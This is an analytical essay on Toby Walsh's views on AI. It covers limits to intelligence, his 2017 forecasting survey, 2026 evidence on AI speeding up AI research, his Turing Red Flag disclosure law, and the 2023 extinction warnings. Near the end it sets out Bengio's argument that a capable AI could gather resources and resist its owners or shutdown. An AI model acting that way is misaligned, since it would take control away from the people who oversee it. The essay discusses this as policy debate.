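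Walsh also expects limits to intelligence itself. Some would come from physics, such as the speed of light, and others might emerge from complexity, much as the size of primates' brains seems to limit the size of their social groups. Yampolskiy replied that the limits may be too far away to matter and, less convincingly, that physical constants might change. His main point is enough to answer Walsh, because a limit rules out endless growth but not a rapid rise from the human level to that limit. Walsh's argument works only if the limit is close to human intelligence, and he concedes that there is no reason to suppose it is.

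Computational complexity sets a more exact limit. If solving a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer that doubles in speed can handle a problem only one unit larger in the same time, so exponential progress in hardware yields only linear progress on the problem. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, however fast the computer. Yampolskiy accepted these limits but said that a superintelligence need not solve such problems, since plenty of solvable ones remain. His reply seems right, because people face the same limits and a machine could still far outperform them on the problems that both can solve, especially with the approximate methods that Walsh admits AI mostly uses.

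### The survey of 2017 and the title of *2062*

Walsh's own forecast was one researcher's guess, but he also surveyed 849 people between 20 January and 5 February 2017. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) covers 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of an article in The Conversation about a poker-playing program. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* gives the same total.

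Most of the questions were about jobs. Respondents went through 70 occupations and marked those at risk of automation within two decades. The last question asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as a computer able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were:

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers of The Conversation |
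|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The two groups of experts also thought fewer jobs were at risk than the readers did. On average, the AI experts counted 31, the roboticists 29 and the readers 36.5. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare than the public feared, and that someone should dampen the public's expectations.

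Walsh had reason to want a new survey because 72 of the 170 respondents to an earlier one, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had come from a conference on artificial general intelligence and might be expected to think it was near. That survey had produced a median of 2040 for a 50% chance. Walsh's experts were a broader sample of the field. His lay group was less representative, since its members had chosen to read about AI beating people at poker, and most were young, well educated and fairly affluent.

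The dates are less exact than they look. Respondents could choose only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never", and Walsh calculated the medians by interpolating between these options. The figure of 2061 therefore means somewhere between 2050 and 2075. The medians of 2109 and 2118 are even harder to interpret because they fall after the last date on the list. Walsh must have assigned some date to "after 2100", but he does not say which.

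His 2018 book *2062* takes its title from this survey. According to the review site Mal Warwick on Books, the experts saw a 50% chance of machines as smart as people by 2062, and the review quotes Walsh's figure of 2112 for a 90% chance. Neither year appears in the survey's published results, but an average of the two expert groups, weighted by size, gives both. (The reviewer's figure of 500 AI professionals is wrong. There were 301 experts, and the group of over 500 was the lay one.) Publicity for the book dropped the uncertainty. According to *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018), experts said that human-level AI "will be achieved in the year 2062", although they had given it only a 50% chance by then.

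In the book Walsh again rejects a technological singularity, and asks how machines as intelligent as people would affect work, war, equality, privacy and politics. *It's Alive!*, published a year earlier, has a more playful list of ten predictions for 2050. He expects, for example, that governments will ban people from driving, computers will hire and fire workers, and a robot team will beat Germany at football. These predictions are not due yet, and none requires a machine that can redesign itself.

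Some of his shorter-term judgements are easier to check. In the 2017 paper he listed manipulation, common-sense reasoning and natural language understanding as fundamental obstacles. Within about six years, natural language understanding was no longer an obvious obstacle. His advice to dampen expectations also looks worse in hindsight. The philosopher Toby Ord, who is on the sceptical side of the current debate, told Wiblin in July 2026 that artificial general intelligence "could easily be more than a decade away". Even that view is compatible with the lay readers' median of 2039.

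### AI doing AI research in 2026

By 2026 there was a way to test Walsh's meta-intelligence argument. AI systems do much more than prove mathematical identities. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The same kind of general-purpose model also works on AI research, which consists largely of text, code and mathematics. Walsh's distinction still makes sense for the systems he had in mind, which each learned one task.

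The best evidence on how much the models help comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and was given unusual access to internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that since October 2025 capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no strong diminishing returns.

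Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

One rival interpretation does not require self-improvement. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused that speed-up. Anthropic's speed-up, a year or so later, may be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving later. METR's explanation could still be right, but a doubling in speed at one company is not enough evidence to decide between the two.

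METR's tests of public models also give a mixed picture. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons had doubled every four months on METR's original set of tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially after METR added much longer ones. But models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models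 still need people to decide which research is worth doing, and that skill is closer than programming or mathematics to what Walsh meant by improving one's own intelligence.

Work inside companies looks harder for AI models than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's tests. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times the length seen at OpenAI and 41 times the length seen at Google.

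### The pretraining data and the problem of scale

In November, OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which provides a different kind of evidence. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the training that teaches it to reason and follow instructions. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic measure, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

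This shows that OpenAI's base models improved abruptly, but not that AI caused the improvement. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the default explanation should be ordinary human research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the change as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly due to a backlog of research that OpenAI can clear only once. The measurement may also be flawed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI's admission that the sample was small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape.

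Walsh's quibble about scales is a practical problem here. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model loss broke from its trend in 2026 while two broader indices of capability did not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use longer outputs. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns by trial and reward.

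Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon that doubles steadily therefore does not represent a steady gain in ability. Anyone who claims that intelligence is growing exponentially has to specify how they are measuring it.

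Walsh also thought that bigger data sets and networks, rather than better algorithms, explained most of deep learning's success. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. This supports Walsh's account of how the field advances, at least at small scale. It is weaker support for his doubt that machine intelligence will run away, since AI could also help produce better data.

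### Faster progress and runaway progress

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates two questions that the news about Anthropic had conflated: how soon AI will be able to do all AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Walsh draws a similar distinction. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner than before, but he is only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion.

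Davidson turns Walsh's argument about diminishing returns into a loop with three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second might still fail, because research also requires experiments, and extra labour cannot indefinitely replace the computing power they need. He thinks the third is slightly stronger than he had assumed. The result, he says, "still could go either way". In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, he adds that some new methods only help in larger training runs, which would slow progress at a company whose computing power had stopped growing, though he guesses that the effect is small.

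The singularity that Walsh doubts would need the speed-up itself to keep growing as the models improve. A speed-up that stays at twofold, even if AI caused all of it, makes progress faster but does not make it run away, and a single comparison between two periods cannot show that the speed-up is growing. The evidence does count against his suggestion that we "might just have to program much of this painfully ourselves". Ord also thinks that self-improvement will probably not cause an intelligence explosion, so Walsh's conclusion still has serious defenders, although Ord gave his interview four months before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

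Walsh's recent statements are more urgent in tone, but he does not seem to have given a new date to replace 2062. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, Walsh (2025) wrote that there was "a lot of hype" around AI and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had much to gain from talking up its abilities. In February 2026 he told Australia's National Press Club that the country was ill-prepared for artificial general intelligence, according to a summary of Blair (2026), *Top AI Expert Warns Australia Is Unprepared for Future Challenges*. That October he was presenting a new book, *God AI*, at a Sydney library, in a talk that the Weekly Times' *Author's platform* (2026) advertised as a guide to "what to expect when machines outsmart us". These statements don't prove that he has shortened his forecast, because he was already writing that "we need to start planning today" in 2016, when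 he thought superhuman machines were at least thirty years away.

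## Disclosure by machines, present harms and the extinction warnings of 2023

Outside warfare, Walsh's most specific proposal for regulating AI is a law to prevent people from mistaking computers for humans, which can happen without superhuman AI. He called for it in *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) and named the law after Alan Turing, the computing pioneer who suggested in 1950 that researchers test a machine's intelligence by seeing whether it could pass for human in conversation.

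### The Turing Red Flag law

The law would require designers to build an autonomous system so that it is unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, which rules out deliberate imitation. It would also require the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent, which should clear up accidental confusion. Agents include other AI systems, so if you send a bot to negotiate the price of a car, Walsh wants the dealer's bot to identify itself to yours.

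He presented this as a summary of the law's intent and left the wording to lawyers and technologists. For the time being, he counted anything with some freedom to act on its own as an autonomous system. He expected negotiators to leave the exact definitions until last to keep room for bargaining, and he expected the same in negotiations on autonomous weapons.

The red flag comes from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person carrying one to walk in front of any motor vehicle. Walsh admits that the rule was too restrictive and that the railways profited from it. He wants to keep only the principle that the public deserves a warning until society has adjusted to a new technology. He notes that a car first killed a pedestrian in Britain in 1896, the year Parliament lifted the restriction, and that by 1926 there was one serious injury a year for every 13 vehicles. But the old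 law prevented injuries mainly by keeping vehicles at walking pace, the part he thinks went too far. A label doesn't slow a machine down, so it can help only by changing how people behave around it.

Self-driving cars are Walsh's best example of how disclosure by machines might work. A driver who knows that the car ahead is autonomous can expect it to stop when the light changes, wait its turn at a junction and slow down at an unexpected diversion. Walsh suggested marking the cars with special number plates or a flashing magenta light, and thought they should also broadcast their position and speed. Nevada's 2011 law, the first anywhere to allow such cars on the road, did not require any identification, which Walsh called "a real oversight".

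These benefits depend on the car driving well, which a label does not guarantee. Walsh suggests that drivers could follow an autonomous car more closely in fog because its radar can detect whether the road is clear, but this would be dangerous if the radar failed. A pushy driver could also use the label to pick out cars that will always give way. Walsh cites a reported near-miss in June 2015, when a Google car cut off one from Delphi, but both were autonomous and a label would not have shown what either was about to do. Broadcasting their planned movements might have helped, but requiring that would be more demanding than requiring identification.

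His other cases are closer to the law's purpose. When Walsh asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, a human or an AI, it gave a joke instead of an answer each time. Few adults would be fooled, but his five-year-old daughter had a doll that answered questions through Siri, and he worried that people with dementia could be fooled too. In online poker, bots have an unfair advantage because they never tire and calculate the odds very accurately. Most poker sites already banned them.

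Walsh found computer-written text the hardest case. By 2015 the Associated Press was using a program to write most of its reports on US company earnings. The program is barely autonomous and doesn't converse with anyone, so the law, read narrowly, would not cover it. Walsh thought readers could do without labels on weather maps and tables of share prices but might want them on match reports. He also asked about football commentary by a computer that sounds like Lionel Messi, and about piano music composed by a computer in the style of Chopin. He was sure that a line should be drawn but did not say where.

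The main objection Walsh answered was that the law was premature and would add to the hype about AI. He replied that self-driving cars were only a few years away, that a new technology is most dangerous while people are getting used to it, and that society could repeal the law later. He also argued that computers were already fooling people. He once assumed that an algorithm recognised the fruit at a self-service checkout, until a friend pointed out the camera through which a human operator was doing it. When he gave students Sony's robot dog, Aibo, they soon credited it with feelings.

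Neither anecdote supports his law very well. At the checkout, a person had passed for a machine, which the law would still allow. The students knew that the dog was a robot. In Walsh's other example, a secretary asked to be left alone to talk to ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, though she knew it was a program because she had watched its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, build it. Disclosure can correct a mistake about what something is, but people may still trust it too much or grow attached to it.

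This makes robot companions for the elderly a difficult case. Walsh concedes that robots that pass for human might make better carers, and he does not say whether the law should exempt them. A notice at the start of a conversation does little for someone who forgets it a minute later, and repeating it could cause distress. The first part of his law would go further and prohibit the lifelike design.

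The law would also conflict with the Turing test, which a machine passes by being mistaken for a human. Walsh expected researchers to replace the test with tests of explicit skills. Yet in *The Meta-Turing Test*, Walsh (2017) proposed a version that still depends on imitation. He was reacting to a chatbot that had fooled a third of its judges in 2014 by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and dodging their questions. In his version, humans and machines judge each other. A machine passes if people consistently take it for human and it can reliably spot the machines that people can spot. Evasive answers would no longer be enough to pass, but his own law would still prohibit a machine that passed.

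### Later disclosure laws and the 2019 Australian report

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower than Walsh's proposal. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. A clear notice is enough to comply. The law would allow Siri's jokes, as well as a bot that posed as a friend without trying to sell anything. A second Californian law, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap by requiring operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for human.

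Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is closer to what Walsh wanted. Providers must design systems that deal directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Some police systems are exempt. Providers of tools that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake (a realistic fake of a real person, place or event) must disclose this, though the duty is lighter for art and satire. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

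These rules settle some of the cases Walsh left open. An earnings report that an editor has checked needs no label, but commentary in Messi's cloned voice does. A broadcaster could probably play the imitation Chopin without telling listeners. Walsh had proposed that bots identify themselves to other bots, but neither California nor the EU requires this. The similarities between his proposals and these laws do not show that he influenced either set of laws, since a duty to disclose is a fairly obvious remedy for deception.

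In 2018 Walsh chaired the expert group for a report by the Australian Council of Learned Academies on what AI would mean for Australia. The country's chief scientist, Alan Finkel, had requested the report on behalf of the Commonwealth Science Council, which advised the government. In the report, published in 2019, the group recommended a national framework for AI and an independently led body to bring together government, universities, business and the public.

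The government published voluntary ethics principles for AI later that year, but these came from a separate project at Data61. In 2021 the government announced a National AI Centre within CSIRO, the national science agency. The centre resembled the body that Walsh's group wanted, except that it was not independent. It is unclear how much the report influenced the centre's creation.

### *Machines Behaving Badly* and *Faking It*

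In *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022), Walsh examines the ethical problems of AI already in use. He argues that programming a decision forces people to be explicit about values they used to leave vague. He said this "could be the golden age of philosophy" in *Who's Afraid of AI?* (2023), a UNSW Centre for Ideas panel at the Sydney Writers' Festival.

The panel's example was a hospital with too few ventilators. The journalist Tracey Spicer feared that an algorithm trained on biased data would choose a 30-year-old over a 55-year-old like her. Walsh replied that doctors already make such choices informally. Computers "do exactly what you tell them to do", he said, so society would have to decide openly whose life comes first.

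That is true of a rule that someone writes down, but less true of a system that learns from past decisions, because its developers may never state a priority. Spicer gave an example later in the discussion. Amazon had tried to remove the bias from a program that sorted job applications, but the program kept rejecting women because it found other clues, such as membership of a women's basketball team, although nobody had told it to do so. Walsh agreed that such hiring software was "a disaster", but he did not take back his remark about computers doing what they are told.

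Walsh would object to some machine decisions even if they were unbiased. In an interview with Suman (2023), *A world where human intelligence is no longer the pinnacle*, he said that well-trained machines might make fairer decisions than people, but he still would not let them decide anyone's liberty. He makes the same kind of moral objection to autonomous weapons.

In *Toby Walsh on the Artificial in Artificial Intelligence*, Walsh (2023) told a festival audience in May 2023 that *Faking It*, which came out that October, was about "fake AI and AI fakes". By "fake AI" he meant that machine intelligence only resembles ours. He compared it to an octopus, which can open jars and escape from tanks, but has about 60% of its brain in its legs and evolved its intelligence separately from ours. He said people should expect AI to be at least as foreign and should be careful about what they entrust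 to it, just as he would not give an octopus a machine gun.

The fakes in the second half of that phrase take the problem of 2015 much further. Walsh imagined someone training a chatbot on Donald Trump's tweets and speeches, giving it a clone of his voice, and having it ring every voter in the United States. This is like the Messi example, but it could affect an election. The Turing Red Flag law would prohibit it both because the caller imitates a person and because it does not identify itself. In January 2024, a political consultant did something cruder, sending New Hampshire voters a recorded call in a clone of President Biden's voice.

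Fake pictures are harder to regulate in this way. There is no conversation in which a machine could identify itself, so the disclosure has to be a label on the content, as in the EU's rules, and a forger will leave it off. Walsh advised his audience to treat anything they had not witnessed in person as possibly fake, and to ask whether they trusted its source.

This is sensible advice, but Walsh pointed out that it makes genuine evidence easier to deny. He said that Trump had called a real recording of his remarks about women a deepfake. The example is doubtful if Walsh meant the *Access Hollywood* tape, because Trump publicly apologised for it in 2016.

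### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public statements in 2023 warned of larger dangers. In March the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter collected 31,810 signatures. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

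It is unconfirmed whether Walsh signed the letter. He is not among the 16 Australians named in InnovationAus' *Aussie academics join push to pause AI training beyond GPT-4*. Information Age's *Experts demand time out in AI race* mentions another professor at his university, Robert Brooks, but not Walsh. Both lists are partial and date from the first days, when the letter had fewer than 1,500 signatures.

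Walsh probably did not sign the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. His name is not among the several hundred displayed with it, although that list is incomplete. His UNSW colleague Mary-Anne Williams signed, as did many people he had worked or argued with, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Hassabis, Arkin and Yampolskiy.

Walsh's views have to be inferred from what he told audiences at the time. A few days before the extinction statement came out, he spoke at the Sydney festival in response to Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the danger of superintelligence. Walsh agreed that machines would surpass people, since they think faster and have no skull to limit their size. But he called this "a cause for celebration", because such machines could help with diseases and climate change. The real problem, he said, was giving responsibility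 to machines that were "not intelligent enough".

Walsh suspected that clever people fear clever machines because they overrate intelligence, and observed that the people in power are often not the most intelligent. This does not fit his remark moments earlier that humans run the planet because "we were the smart ape". The differences in intelligence between politicians and professors are tiny compared with those between people and other apes, and Hinton worries about a gap of the larger kind.

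On the panel Walsh also dismissed the idea that robots might take over on the grounds that "robots only do what we tell them to do." The best case for the warnings starts from a similar premise. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, Bengio expected AI systems, which had so far pursued goals mainly in closed settings such as chess, to begin pursuing them through actions in the real world. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more money and computing power and is not switched off. A capable system could therefore resist its owners while following their instructions exactly, because they had not foreseen every way of carrying them out. Modern systems also learn much of their behaviour from data, as Amazon's did, so telling them what to do is less exact than Walsh implied.

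Walsh's octopus example supports this worry. If machines will "think and see the world in different ways", people should be less confident about how a very capable one will pursue the goals they give it. Walsh drew this conclusion about machine guns but not about superintelligence.

The signatories had not shown that such a disaster was likely, and they did not explain in their one sentence how it would happen. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British service for journalists, said that if the signatories saw a specific path to extinction, they "should really explain it". That is a fair criticism of the sentence, but a less fair one of Bengio, who had already described how he thought extinction could happen.

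Other critics thought that the warnings drew attention away from existing harms. In Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war?*, Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne said that the discussion overstated AI's power and ignored the real damage it can do. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the March letter cited had voiced concern. Walsh had similar priorities. In his interview with Suman at a literary festival earlier that year, his main worries were AI in warfare, the corruption of democratic debate, and inequality, three problems that he thought made one another worse.

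Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that governments and industry should confront the threat to human existence while also grappling with misuse and misinformation, rather than choose between them. Much of the March letter would also have suited Walsh. Its signatories asked for watermarks to distinguish real content from synthetic, and for liability when AI causes harm.

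But the two sets of concerns call for different measures. A pause in training would not have removed the voice-cloning and image tools that worried Walsh, because the public already had them. A disclosure law would not restrain a system that was dangerous before its release. Legislators have limited time, so the two measures can compete for it.

Walsh's account of the industry suggests how one could lead to the other. He told the panel that Google had held back a chatbot because it might say false and harmful things, then announced its release when Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine. As far as he knew, Google had not fixed the problems. Friends at such companies had told him that they would welcome regulation because they were in "a race to the bottom". If competition can make a company release a chatbot it considers unreliable, it could also make one release a system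 it cannot control, which is much the same thing the March signatories feared.

Walsh differs from the signatories in where he thinks the danger comes from. In nearly all his examples, people use machines to do harm, by deceiving voters, starting wars or releasing bad products. If he is right, talk of machines taking over does distract from the people responsible. But if trained systems can pursue aims that nobody chose, then Amazon's hiring program was a mild early case of the failure that the signatories feared, and work on present harms is partly work on loss of control. Amazon's program supports this second view only in part, because it did something that nobody wanted but did not resist correction on purpose.

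Walsh also took comfort in the weakness of 2023's models. He said they were "terribly poor at reasoning", that nobody yet knew how to fix this, and that people could still outthink them. That reassurance did not last long, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models the following year. His warnings have since become more urgent, but he does not seem to have said that he now fears losing control of AI.
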